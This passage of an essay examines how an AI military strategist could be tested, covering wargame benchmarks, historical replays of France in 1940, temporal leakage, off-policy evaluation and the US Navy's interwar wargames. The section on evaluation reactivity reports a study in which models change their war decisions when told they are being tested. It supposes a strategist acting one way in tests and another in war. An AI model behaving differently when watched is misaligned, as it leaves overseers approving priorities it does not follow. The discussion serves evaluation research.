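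*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 problems based on real conflicts since 1945. It scored each answer on choice of targets, use of resources, timing and preservation of forces, and separately checked whether the answer broke the laws of war. Some models small enough to run on equipment in the field broke these laws in nearly 70% of cases. The models also did worse in complex terrain and when one side was much stronger than the other.

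The problems are tactical by design. When a conflict lasted years or involved more than 100,000 people, Li and colleagues used a single engagement from it, because they wanted to test specific decisions rather than how to manage a whole war. This makes answers easier to grade, but it leaves out most of what an AI strategist would do. Only 19 of the 136 problems come from wars between states.

### Comparing language models with experts

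In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and then had language models simulate such teams. The models' choices were similar to the experts' overall, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices varied with the model and its instructions. In simulated discussions, the players agreed with one another far too readily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

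Those models are now several generations old, so the study is poor evidence of how aggressive current ones are. Repeating it with newer models would still only show whether they behave like experts. None of those experts has managed a war between the United States and China, so a model that disagreed with them might be either reckless or right.

### When a system knows that it is being tested

All these trials assume that a system will plan in a war as it did in the test. Evaluation reactivity is a change in a model's behaviour when it is told, or infers, that someone is testing it. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) measured this change in a decision about starting a war.

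Chupilkin told 20 language models from 13 developers that each was the leader of a country considering a full-scale war to force another government to change its policy. Each prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost as either low or high, which makes 32 combinations. Each model rated its willingness to order the war from 0 to 100, ten times for each combination. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with "You are tested for alignment with human values" added to the start of each prompt, which brought the total to 12,800 judgements.

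The extra sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3 points. All 20 models became less willing, though by very different amounts. Gemini 3.5 Flash's willingness fell by 5.4 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

The factor that most affected the ratings also changed. Without the sentence, it was the chance of success for 17 models and civilian victims for the other three. With the sentence, it was the chance of success for only eight models and civilian victims for 12.

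The models had mainly given less weight to the reasons for going to war, and there is little evidence that they had given more weight to civilian victims. Chupilkin rescaled the scores because all the ratings had moved closer to zero. On the new scale, the effect of a high chance of success fell from 1.14 standard deviations to 0.79, and that of domestic support fell from 0.60 to 0.30. Military losses and economic cost also mattered less. The effect of civilian victims rose only from 0.81 to 0.88, a change that could be due to chance.

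The study has important limits. Chupilkin tested only one very direct sentence, and he can't separate the effect of "tested" from that of "alignment" or "human values". A model may have treated the sentence as a hint about what the user wanted, in which case the effect has little to do with testing. The prompts gave no numbers for casualties or costs, and the 20 models are not a random sample. He didn't publish his analysis plan beforehand, and developers can change their models without notice. He stresses that the results don't show that any model was deceptive. The models also didn't plan anything, and a model that was planning might react less, or differently.

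Even so, the result is a serious problem for a record built on wargames. An AI strategist might choose the blockade in a game because it spares civilians, but choose a landing in the war because it is more likely to succeed. The ministry would then have approved the system based on priorities it doesn't follow in war. A system could also gamble in games because nobody dies, then become timid in a real war. Human players may also behave differently in games than in war, but armies have also seen how their officers behave in real operations.

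Chupilkin recommends comparing a system's behaviour when the purpose of a test is obvious with its behaviour when the purpose is less obvious. A staff could give the system pairs of identical planning problems, label one in each pair an exercise, and compare the plans, allowing for how much the system's answers vary when the same problem is repeated. If none of 59 independent pairs differed by more than this normal variation, the staff could be 95% confident that the label changes at most 5% of plans. Staffs also write plans in peacetime for wars that may never come. They could ask the system for such plans, based on current intelligence, without telling it whether anyone would carry them out.

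These tests cover only the clues that the testers think of. A real war would produce months of consistent news, satellite images and casualty reports, which no wargame could fully imitate. During a war, the staff could tell the system that it was in an exercise, hoping it would behave as it had in tests. But this would work only if the system failed to detect the difference, and a system that treated the deaths as imaginary might plan too boldly.

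## Can an AI strategist be tested on past wars?

Unlike a wargame, a past war had real intelligence reports, real weather and an enemy with something to lose. In a historical replay, the AI strategist plans for that war using only what its side's commanders knew at the time. Historians have documented far more campaigns than any army will fight in the next century, so replays could produce many more results than new wars will.

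The German attack on France in May 1940 shows both the attraction and the difficulties of testing an AI strategist on past wars. The two sides had about the same number of divisions, and the Allies had more tanks. The French commander, Maurice Gamelin, expected the main attack in central Belgium and planned to meet it there with his best mobile forces. He also sent the Seventh Army, his main mobile reserve, towards Breda in the Netherlands. But the strongest German force came further south, through the wooded hills of the Ardennes. It crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later. Gamelin had almost nothing left to stop it with, and France signed an armistice on 22 June.

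### How a replay would work

Testers could replay the campaign from the French side as follows:

1. Choose the date on which the system must plan, here 9 May 1940, the day before the attack.
2. Assemble the papers that Gamelin's staff had, such as maps, troop strengths, railway timetables and intelligence reports. Errors stay in. French intelligence greatly overestimated the number of German tanks, so the system must receive the inflated figure.
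3. Keep later knowledge from the system, either by disguising the campaign or by using a model whose training text ends before the chosen date.
4. Ask for a plan, along with probabilities for events that testers can check, such as German tanks reaching the Meuse within four days. Lock the answers.
5. Compare the forecasts with the record, and give the plan to expert graders who don't know who wrote it.

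Even the choice of documents can reveal the outcome, because people keep and index them according to what later mattered. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found the same problem in search engines. When they searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the top results were about American politics, although the date had no strong link to politics until 2021. A thick folder on Sedan would hint at where the Germans attacked. Testers could reduce this risk by including everything that reached headquarters in a given month, if it survives.

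The fact that a question is in a test can also give away its answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the test is taking place in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found shortcuts of this kind in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and at least 10% in another. An AI strategist might likewise guess that the obvious defence failed in a campaign, because testers would probably not have chosen the campaign otherwise.

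### When the model already knows the ending

Language models are trained on histories of past wars, so a good plan for a campaign in France may only reflect accounts of the Battle of Sedan. Researchers call this temporal leakage. They have measured it mostly with forecasting questions, which have clear answers.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023, then compared the models' performance on questions settled before their training ended and questions settled afterwards. Models that had really set their later knowledge aside should have done about equally well on both. The instruction removed only 48% of the gap in performance between the two sets.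 It removed 91% on business questions, but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, the subjects closest to war.

The later questions may have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell within DeepSeek-V3.2's training period but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek's Brier score (the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where lower is better) was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions new to both. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one quarter, but it points to leakage rather than difficulty.

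Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the written reasoning contained no reference to later events, yet these models had larger gaps than the others. If a model explained its plan for 1940 without mentioning later events, that would therefore be poor evidence that it had not used its memory of them.

Even a little leakage can also greatly improve a forecaster's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a pull that moves an honest forecast part of the way towards the truth. Suppose an honest forecaster on 9 May 1940 would have given a 10% chance that German troops would reach the Channel within two weeks. They did, so the forecast's squared error would be (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. A pull of 30% would raise the forecast to 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 100% = 37% and cut the error to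 0.40, about half. A pull of 50% would remove three quarters of the error. Graders would probably attribute a 37% forecast to unusual foresight rather than memory.

On this model, leakage inflates scores most when the result surprised people at the time and the training text covered it well. Both conditions hold for France in 1940 and many other campaigns that staff colleges teach.

Testers often look for leakage by checking whether a model does better on events from before its training ended. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. It indicated leakage in four of five leading models on questions whose answers none of them could have seen, because models also have more legitimate knowledge of the period around the end of their training. They don't conclude that researchers should abandon tests on past events, and testers can measure leakage by comparing the model with a similar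 one whose training ended earlier. But this comparison exaggerates the leakage unless the second model benefits as much from recent background knowledge as the first, and no such second model exists for a test set in 1940.

### Disguising the war

Testers could instead change the names and dates. Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) did this in *SocietyBench* for five recent events, including a conflict between the United States and Iran. They replaced every name, moved all the dates by up to 180 days, and rejected any event that a panel of three language models could still identify. Restoring the real names and dates improved the tested models' probability forecasts by only 1.0 point out of 100 on average.

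This is the best evidence that a disguise can work, but the small difference has other possible explanations. The real names would also make little difference if the model had identified the events despite the disguise, or if it had never learned how they ended.

Famous wars are also harder to disguise. Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, had language models play the countries in both world wars and described each country's leadership, forces, resources, history, policy and public morale. A similar description of Britain in 1914, as a constitutional monarchy with a dominant navy, would probably identify the country even without its name. Moving Germany's May 1940 attack on France by six months would hide the date but put the campaign in November, when the roads and flying weather would be different.

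The more details testers change to disguise a past war, the less of the original problem remains. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) found that removing names and figures from financial texts also removed information that models needed to interpret them. A model may therefore score lower on an anonymised war even if it never relied on remembering the outcome. For example, a planner that doesn't know the hills are the Ardennes may do worse because it can't use what it knows about the terrain there.

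### Models trained only on old text

Leakage would disappear if the model's training had ended before the war began. For current systems, this leaves very little history to test on. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) lists 16 February 2026 as the end of GPT-5.6 Sol's training data, so testers could use only campaigns planned after that date. Those campaigns won't stay usable for long. *Hindcast* (2026) points out that questions safe for this year's models leak into the training of next year's.

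Several groups have therefore trained new models only on old text. The largest described so far is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). The University of Zurich's Ranke-4B is smaller but better suited to a test on the fall of France. According to daily.dev, the training text for its versions stops at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, and the text for the 1939 version would show that Europe was close to war, or already in it, but not how France fell.

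Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. Libraries often file a journal under the year it first appeared, so a volume from the 1960s can carry a date from before 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced two of their model's errors to such volumes, which had given it information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The model talkie has some details of the Second World War and of the later division of Germany, which reveals a good deal about who won.

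Luo and colleagues tested several of these models on historical events. Even by a lenient standard, no model could describe more than 0.9% of the events that took place after its training text was supposed to end. Leakage is low partly because these models can recall little about any events. By a strict standard, talkie correctly described 34.5% of earlier events, and the best version of the 1913 model described only 6.2%.

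Models trained on old text are also too weak to plan a campaign. Given examples of computer code, talkie could write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. Levine and colleagues estimate that enough old text exists to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far behind current systems. Published text would also leave out most of what a general staff knew, since war plans and intelligence reports were secret. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who lead the Ranke project, add in *History LLMs* that such models inherit the biases of whichever archives survived.

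More text is available for recent wars. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of training sets that end in each year from 2013 to 2024, with about 100 billion tokens for each year. A model whose training data ended in 2021 could replay Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine with no information about how it went. But its success or failure would be little evidence of whether a ministry should trust a much more capable system with different training.

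### What the enemy would have done instead

A second problem is that we can't check the results of advice nobody followed, even if the planner doesn't know how the war ended. Suppose it advises France to keep the Seventh Army in reserve behind Sedan instead of sending it to Breda, as Gamelin did. Many people have since thought that this would have been wiser, but there is no record of how it would have turned out.

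Medical researchers face a similar problem when they want to know how a new treatment policy would have worked on past patients. Their method, off-policy evaluation, estimates the results of one policy from records of another. The basic version gives each past case a weight:

weight = (probability that the new policy would take the recorded action) / (probability that the old policy took it)

Suppose doctors gave a drug to a random 10% of 1,000 patients, and the new policy would give it to everyone. The 100 patients who got the drug each get a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and the other 900 get a weight of zero. The weighted average then estimates how all 1,000 would have done on the drug.

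The effective sample size is the number of ordinary cases that the weighted cases are equivalent to. It equals the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares, which here is (100 × 10)² / (100 × 10²) = 100. If the doctors had given the drug to only one patient in 1,000, the whole estimate would depend on that patient, and if they had never given it, there would be no cases to estimate from.

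The effective sample shrinks quickly when a policy involves a series of decisions, because the weights multiply. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an analysis of stroke treatment in which the records of 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of only 93.6. There are far fewer military campaigns than patient records, and each campaign involves an even longer series of decisions. Suppose, generously, that one side in each of the 95 wars on the Correlates of War list had faced the same ten decisions, with a 50% chance of making each one as the AI would. The chance that all ten decisions matched the AI's in at least one war would be about 9%.

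*DOLCE* (2025) explains that when nobody ever took the proposed action, the data contain no information about its results, so the estimate can have a bias that no statistical method removes. Analysts may not notice this because, as *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) points out, the missing cases aren't in the records and so don't show up in the weights. The method therefore works best for plans close to what past commanders did, and fails for original plans, which are the main reason to want an AI strategist.

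Off-policy evaluation also requires analysts to know everything that influenced both the old decisions and their results. Doctors may give a drug to the patients they expect to recover, which makes the drug look better than it is. Similarly, commanders attack when they think the enemy is weak, often for reasons they never write down.

In the French case, the German response matters most. With the Seventh Army in reserve behind Sedan, the French might have thrown the Germans back across the Meuse. The Germans might also have bombed the army's trains, or halted to wait for their infantry. If they had learned of the reserve before 10 May, they might have attacked elsewhere. They had already rewritten their plan that winter, after an aircraft carrying parts of an earlier version came down in Belgium. Analysts can simulate the German response, but the attrition models they fit to old battles don't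 predict how a general will react to a surprise.

The record stays useful for a short time after a plan departs from it. For example, the German columns were already in position on 9 May, and an army near Sedan would hardly have slowed them before they reached the Meuse. Testers could also restart the replay each day from the real situation and ask for a new plan and new forecasts. This would produce dozens of answers from one campaign, but it would not show whether the system's own plan would have avoided the disasters it was asked to deal with.

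### Famous campaigns and used-up tests

The best-documented campaigns are not a fair sample of war. Historians write most about large, decisive and surprising campaigns, and hardly anyone studies landings that planners sensibly cancelled. Paleka and colleagues found a similar bias in forecasting questions that researchers generate from old news, because newspapers seldom report events that, as expected, didn't happen.

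Testing on past wars could reward recklessness if historians document successes more often than failures. Suppose bold attacks through difficult country succeed 30% of the time, but historians are three times as likely to document a success as a failure. Successes would then make up 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56%, of the documented attacks. If a planner always favoured such attacks, its choices would look right in most replays, but it would lose most of its real campaigns.

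Past wars also become less useful as tests when developers tune a system on them. If developers try many versions on the same campaigns, the best score will partly reflect luck, and that version will probably score lower on new campaigns. An independent body could keep some replays secret and use each only once, but there are few other past campaigns to replace them. Once a campaign's results are published, later models may learn from those results too.

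### What replays can still test

Like simulations, replays can expose gross errors, such as a plan for France that needs more trains than the railways had. Leakage can make a failure more telling, because a planner whose training data may have included the campaign's outcome should have found the task easier. The exception is a model told to think like a French general of 1940, which may copy Gamelin's mistakes because it is playing the part.

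Testers can also score forecasts of events that the plan would not have changed. French commanders expected the Germans to need more than a week to cross the Meuse in force, but the Germans crossed on the fourth day. A system that predicted this from the papers of 9 May, rather than from memory, would have shown skill at judging how fast an army can move. Italy's entry into the war on 10 June would be a poor test, because Mussolini was waiting for France to collapse and a better French plan might have kept him out. Accurate forecasts would support only part of a plan, and leakage would still distort the scores unless testers chose obscure campaigns or ones that began after the model's training ended.

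The most useful replay would probably be a contest between the system and staff officers on the same disguised campaign. Neither side's plan was carried out, but graders can compare how well each used the same papers. Officers who recognise the campaign can say so, and the testers can drop their results. A model's answers might not reveal that it recognised the campaign, so the testers should also change some facts to make the remembered answer wrong. For example, they could add reconnaissance reports of the German tanks gathering in the north. A system that still kept its reserve behind the disguised Sedan, and gave no good reason from the papers, would probably be relying on memory.

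An army could run 37 such contests in a few months, enough to distinguish a strategist that wins 70% of the time from one that wins 50%. The result would show only whose plans experts prefer.

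## How well did the US Navy test its doctrine before the Pacific War?

Between the world wars, the US Navy tried to learn how to fight a war with Japan across the Pacific. It held 21 large exercises at sea, called the Fleet Problems, from 1923 to 1940, and its officers played wargames every year at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. The war began in December 1941, so historians can compare what the navy learned with what happened.

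The navy had little experience to draw on. Its last conventional naval war had been against Spain in 1898, and in the First World War it had mostly hunted submarines. Nobody knew what large numbers of aircraft would do to a fleet.

### The Fleet Problems

Each Fleet Problem was the climax of a year's training. The navy divided its ships into opposing fleets, gave each commander a mission and largely let him decide how to carry it out. Crews sailed real ships and flew real aircraft, but umpires decided which bombs and shells would have hit. *To Train the Fleet for War* (Nofi, 2010) describes each exercise, the issues it raised and the conclusions officers drew.

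Both fleets in each Fleet Problem were American, so one American admiral won and another lost. The exercises therefore added nothing to the navy's record of victories. They could only test whether an idea worked against an opponent who was free to counter it.

The best-known example is Fleet Problem IX, in January 1929, when one fleet attacked the Panama Canal and another defended it. In the first Fleet Problem, six years earlier, a single aircraft had stood in for a carrier's air group in a mock attack on the canal. By 1929 the navy had two huge new carriers, *Saratoga* with the attackers and *Lexington* with the defenders. *Saratoga* left the main fleet with one cruiser as escort, swept wide to the south and launched about 70 aircraft before dawn on 26 January. They reached the canal and "bombed" its locks. Later that day, the umpires ruled that the defenders had sunk *Saratoga* three times.

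Aviators had shown that a fast carrier could leave the battleships behind and strike a vital target by surprise, though sceptics could point out that the carrier had not survived the day. A navy might well accept that loss to close the canal. But the canal could not move, so the raid was little test of whether carriers could find and hit a fleet at sea. Nor did anyone learn what real bombs would have done to the locks.

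Two exercises off Hawaii resembled the later Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. In a joint exercise with the Army in February 1932, just before that year's Fleet Problem, Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell took both carriers ahead of the slower battleships and launched about 150 aircraft at Oahu at dawn on a Sunday. He surprised the defenders, but the umpires doubted that carriers could attack a strongly defended Oahu without heavy losses. In 1938, during Fleet Problem XIX, *Saratoga* again launched a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, from about 100 miles away.

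The umpires' doubt was reasonable if the defenders were alert, and the Japanese thought they might lose several carriers at Pearl Harbor in 1941. But Yarnell's attack nearly ten years earlier had shown that the defenders might not be alert, and the navy discounted this useful result.

### The games at Newport

Friedman (2017), in *Winning a Future War*, argues that the war games at Newport prepared the navy in ways the Fleet Problems could not. These exercises at sea were short and expensive, so planners had to make sure the fleets met. In one game, by contrast, the American fleet slipped away northwards and the Japanese commander spent weeks searching for it, which taught the players how large the Pacific is.

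A game of a whole campaign went roughly as follows:

1. Each student wrote an "estimate of the situation", which set out what the enemy could do, what his own side could do and what he therefore decided.
2. The players sat in separate rooms and drew their ships' movements on tracing paper. Staff copied these onto a master chart and told players only what their ships could have seen.
3. Players communicated by written message, with delays for coding and transmission.
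4. When the fleets met, the director could move the fight to a large game board, where each move stood for three minutes and screens hid ships that were out of sight.
5. Staff worked out the hits and damage, and afterwards wrote a history of the game from the players' records and criticised their decisions.

The rules measured damage in penetrating hits from a 14-inch shell. A battleship might have a life of ten to twenty such hits, and hits from other weapons counted as fractions or multiples of one. The War College professor Jon Scott Logel says in the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a webinar with Friedman, that working out the results of a three-minute move in the 1930s could take 57 minutes. At that rate, an hour of battle would take 19 hours to score.

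Despite all this detail, the rules were not accurate. In 1922 Admiral William Sims, the college's president, used its tables to argue that a new naval treaty had left the American fleet weaker than the British. Friedman found that the tables greatly overrated the main British gun. With a realistic figure, the American battle line came out ahead. Estimates of bomb damage were even less certain. In 1925 a 1,000-pound bomb counted as two 14-inch hits. By 1931 it took four such bombs to damage a carrier as much as one 14-inch hit, so the bomb's assumed effect had fallen to an eighth of its earlier value without a war in between.

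The rules also deliberately left out lucky hits. In the war, single hits blew up the British battlecruiser *Hood* and the American battleship *Arizona*. At Midway in June 1942, American dive bombers destroyed four Japanese carriers with a few bombs each. Under the rules, those bombs would have wrecked the carriers' flight decks but not sunk the ships. Leaving out luck made it easier to judge the players' decisions, much as poker researchers correct for the luck of the cards. But it also hid how quickly a fleet could lose its most valuable ships.

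### What passed between the games and the sea

The Naval War College in Newport and the fleet passed questions back and forth. In one war game at the college, Captain Joseph Reeves commanded the American side's aircraft and saw how much depended on landing them quickly. He later took charge of the fleet's aircraft and experimented on the small carrier *Langley*. His crews put a barrier across the deck and parked aircraft in front of it as they landed, instead of taking each one below before the next landed. The college then changed its game rules to match. The interval between landings fell from two minutes in 1923 to one minute in 1929 and 30 seconds in 1933, so a carrier could recover 60 aircraft in half an hour instead of two hours. At Midway, three American carriers operated about as many aircraft as four Japanese ones.

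The idea of arranging the fleet in a circle, so that it could face attacks from any direction, also came from a game. Commander Roscoe MacFall, a student, devised this formation in 1922. His classmate Chester Nimitz, who would command the Pacific Fleet in the war, persuaded the fleet to try it, and it was standard by 1930.

This exchange corrected errors only where someone could measure what happened in practice. Sailors could time a landing, but they could not drop live bombs on a manned carrier or test how massed fighters would do against massed bombers. On such questions, the fleet's answers were often no better than the college's, because the umpires at sea used rules based on the college's own. If an exercise and a game agreed about bomb damage, it might have been because both used the same number.

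The numbers chosen for the rules could decide a campaign. Under the 1923 rules, an aircraft had a 1 in 20 chance of being wrecked each time it landed on a carrier by day, so it had a 36% chance of surviving 20 landings (0.95^20). By 1933 the risk per landing was 1 in 100, and the chance of surviving 20 landings was 82%. A player following the same plan would have had far more aircraft left under the later rules.

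### The game that changed the war plan

For years the navy planned to sail straight to the Philippines and relieve the American garrison, a plan its officers called the "through ticket to Manila". In the main war game of 1933, the American fleet made this voyage and defeated the Japanese, largely because it had more ships.

Captain Wilbur Van Auken, who evaluated the games, then looked at the condition of the winning fleet. Most of its battleships had underwater damage and would sink if their pumps stopped. Their nearest repair dock was in Hawaii, while the Japanese could go home for repairs. The Japanese had also taken Manila before the fleet arrived. According to Friedman in the Hoover Institution webinar, Van Auken's report led the Chief of Naval Operations to replace the plan with a step-by-step advance, capturing island bases on the way. The navy followed that approach in 1943–45.

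Van Auken found the flaw by asking what would happen next. A tally of victories would have missed it, because this game would have counted in the plan's favour. According to Logel, Van Auken's report also compared routes, scouting and losses across about six years of games against Japan.

Friedman may give the game too much credit for changing the plan. He mentions an Army officer's comment afterwards that the Army had known for years the fleet would come too late. The game's main effect may have been to give the critics a result that naval officers could not easily dismiss.

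### What the navy got right

The United States built far more ships and aircraft than Japan, so its victory is weak evidence that its doctrine was good. The specific lessons are better evidence.

The college correctly predicted Japan's basic strategy. Until 1936 Japan had nine battleships to America's 15. Under Lanchester's square law, which officers widely accepted, this gave the Americans an advantage of 225 to 81. If Japan could put six American battleships out of action as they crossed the Pacific, the two sides would be equal. The players therefore expected Japan to hold back its battleships and wear down the advancing fleet with aircraft, submarines and night torpedo attacks.

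The square law may describe real battles poorly, but that mattered less here because Japanese officers reasoned in much the same way. A model that is wrong about combat can still predict an opponent's choices if the opponent believes it too.

The navy also learned that it would have to bring bases with it. By December 1944 it was repairing damaged warships in a floating dock at Manus, north of New Guinea. War games in which both sides lost huge numbers of aircraft had helped persuade the navy to train many more pilots. All these lessons depended on distances, fuel, repairs and production, which officers could calculate in peacetime.

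The navy was only partly right about carriers. War-game players learned to use them, to expect long battles with island-based aircraft, and to keep carriers away from enemy guns because they were vulnerable. Friedman credits the games with teaching this even to officers who had never flown, such as Raymond Spruance, a cruiser commander who led a carrier force at Midway. But none of the games showed that carriers would replace battleships as the navy's most important ships, and the navy still favoured battleships in its 1939–40 building programme.

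Historians disagree about how much the navy changed its mind. Friedman argues that the games may have contributed decisively to its transformation, and John Lillard's *Playing War* (2016) also defends them against historians who had dismissed them. Craig Felker's *Testing American Sea Power* (2007) puts more weight on the older ideas about sea power that officers brought to the Fleet Problems and tried to fit new weapons into.

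Friedman compares the US Navy with the British and Japanese navies, which he thinks never used games to work through a long Pacific campaign. The comparison supports his case, but three navies are too few to separate the effect of games from the effects of money, geography and treaties. The US Navy's history office also commissioned his book, which portrays one of the navy's own institutions favorably.

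### What it missed

The navy's new torpedo had a magnetic exploder, meant to set off the warhead beneath an enemy ship. Because money was short, the navy fully tested it only once, and that test was misleading. Even a real success in one trial would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 95%. The exploders failed repeatedly in the war. Nimitz's son, a submariner, was one of the officers who worked to fix them, and the Naval Historical Foundation (2022) published his oral history.

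The fleet seldom practised fighting at night, for fear of fatal accidents. Night torpedo attacks were common in the games, but players who had hours to consider a few minutes of battle couldn't experience its speed and confusion. In August 1942, off Savo Island in the Solomons, Japanese cruisers attacked at night and sank four Allied cruisers. The Americans also didn't know about Japan's best torpedo, which ran on oxygen and could travel about 20 kilometres at nearly 50 knots.

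These failures had different causes. The navy could have fired more torpedoes and sailed more often at night, but chose not to because of the cost and danger. Only better intelligence could have revealed the Japanese torpedo, however many games the navy played.

The navy failed to test a large submarine campaign against Japanese trade in its war games, because planners expected Britain to be neutral and feared sinking British merchant ships. A few smaller games did show that submarines would achieve little if they had to follow the rules for stopping and searching merchant ships. The navy abandoned those rules within hours of Pearl Harbor, and its submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost.

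The games also assumed that fighters could seldom protect a carrier once the enemy had found it. That was sensible before radar. But in the Battle of the Philippine Sea in June 1944, American fighters directed with the help of radar destroyed most of the attacking Japanese aircraft.

Even then the navy misjudged its victory. It assumed that Japan was replacing lost pilots as the United States did, and that the surviving Japanese carriers were therefore still dangerous. Four months later, at Leyte Gulf, Admiral William Halsey chased those carriers, which had hardly any aircraft left and were serving as bait. His departure exposed the American landing to Japan's battleships. Friedman attributes the navy's surprise at the kamikazes, pilots who deliberately crashed into ships, to the same assumption. Japan turned to them because few of its remaining pilots could hit a ship any other way.

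According to the U.S. Naval Institute (1946), American naval casualties in the Pacific from February 1945 to the end of the war were almost twice those of any comparable earlier period, mostly because of kamikaze attacks.

### Was Nimitz right that only the kamikazes were a surprise?

After the war, Nimitz praised the Naval War College's games by saying that nothing in the war had been a surprise, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics". Supporters of wargaming still quote him. But Logel says in the Hoover Institution webinar that the remark took its familiar form in 1962, when the college corresponded with the retired admiral to obtain it. Nimitz had trained at the college and won the war, so he may have judged the games generously.

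Taken literally, the claim is false. No surviving war game included the attack on Pearl Harbor, although the exercises off Hawaii came close. None included German victories in Europe leaving the colonies of South-East Asia open to Japan, or the United States fighting for months over Guadalcanal to protect Australia. The Navy also did not expect its torpedoes to be defective.

Friedman's more defensible reading is that the games together resemble an encyclopedia of the kinds of battle a Pacific war could contain. That made them useful for training but not for prediction, because if players try enough different wars, one will probably resemble whatever happens, and nobody could have known in advance which one it would be. Nimitz attended the college in 1922–23, ten years before the game that changed the war plan.

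Nimitz made a more modest claim in a speech to the college's graduates in early December 1941. According to Logel's summary, he told them they had learned to think through a problem, act independently and carry out a general plan while widely separated. He spoke days before the Pacific War began, so hindsight can't have influenced what he said.

### Did Japanese umpires reverse the result of their Midway games?

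Japan's navy also played war games, and its spring 1942 rehearsal of the coming attack on Midway has become the standard warning against rigging the result. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1*, the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Nimitz later did, with similar results, but the umpire called his moves "impossible" and reversed the Japanese losses.

A well-known account by two Japanese officers differs from the American version, in which the umpire overruled a player's plan. In *Midway*, Fuchida and Okumiya (1955) describe a simulated attack on the Japanese carriers by bombers based on the island. Okumiya, an umpire, rolled dice and ruled that nine bombs had hit and two carriers had sunk. Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was in charge of the games, reduced the hits to three, which sank only one carrier. That carrier then reappeared in the next part of the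 games.

The book is not a fully reliable source. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully re-examined the Japanese side of the battle in *Shattered Sword* (2005), and StrategyPage's *Book Review* credits them with discrediting Fuchida's account. Their criticism does not by itself disprove the story of the dice, which Okumiya saw himself. But he and Fuchida first published it, in Japanese, nine years after the games, when people knew that Japan had lost the battle and wanted to know why. Ugaki probably did change a ruling, but the claim that a player foresaw Nimitz's ambush needs better evidence.

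Ugaki's correction may have been more realistic than the dice. In the actual battle, bombers from Midway scored no hits on the Japanese carriers, and aircraft from American carriers did all the fatal damage. He also had a legitimate reason to bring a sunken carrier back, because his officers still had later operations to rehearse. The American controllers of Millennium Challenge also brought back their sunken fleet in 2002.

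If the story is true, his mistake was to treat the loss only as an obstacle to the rehearsal. It was also a reason to ask what would happen if an enemy attacked the carriers while their aircraft were away bombing the island. The Japanese kept their plan and lost all four carriers. Van Auken had asked that kind of question after a victory, and the US Navy had changed its plan as a result.

### Why it worked, and what an opaque planner would lack

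The American method worked as well as it did partly because officers repeated it for two decades, with new players and new equipment. An AI strategist could easily play more games in a night than the college did in that time. But repetition didn't help with the torpedo exploder, which hardly anyone tested, or correct the assumption that every player made about Japanese pilots.

Both sides were also free to try to win. A ministry can arrange this for an AI strategist by having people or other systems play the enemy. However, Friedman says that the Americans who played Japan at Newport made the choices American officers would make. They predicted much of Japan's strategy because geography and numbers would have led any sensible commander to it, but they missed what depended on how Japan trained its pilots and what it would require of them. An AI strategist that played against copies of itself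 would probably make the same kind of mistake.

Frank criticism would be harder to preserve with an AI strategist. Reviewers could still examine the condition of the ships after a victory, as Van Auken did, without knowing how the AI had planned it. But they could not reliably trace any problems they found to a mistaken belief, such as an assumption that docks would be available. At Newport, instructors could read in each student's written estimate what he had believed and how those beliefs had led to his decision. An AI could write such an estimate, but it might not describe the reasoning that had produced the plan.

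An opaque AI strategist would most clearly lack a staff that understands its plan. When the United States entered the war, nearly all its admirals had taken part in the Navy's war games. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Nofi's history points out that the peacetime navy also had few demanding deployments and little turnover, so the same people trained together for years. After the attack on Pearl Harbor put the battleships out of action, they knew which parts of the old plan had depended on those ships. They fought with carriers and submarines until new battleships arrived, then returned to the planned island-by-island advance. An AI strategist could also produce a new plan after such a disaster, perhaps a better one, but its staff would not know why the old plan had worked in the games, so they couldn't tell which results still applied.

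## What does testing reveal to an opponent?

The US Navy learned a great deal from exercises with real ships and aircraft and an opposing fleet that was free to win. Similar exercises would provide some of the best evidence about an AI strategist, and small real operations would provide even better evidence. But foreign satellites, ships and listening posts can observe both, so an opponent also learns the most about how the system fights from the most realistic tests.

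An opponent that sees the tests might notice that the strategist keeps exploiting a gap in the opponent's own defences, such as an unguarded beach, and close the gap. It might also notice a flaw in the strategist's planning, such as always committing its reserves on the third day, and prepare to take advantage of it.

### When states show what they can do

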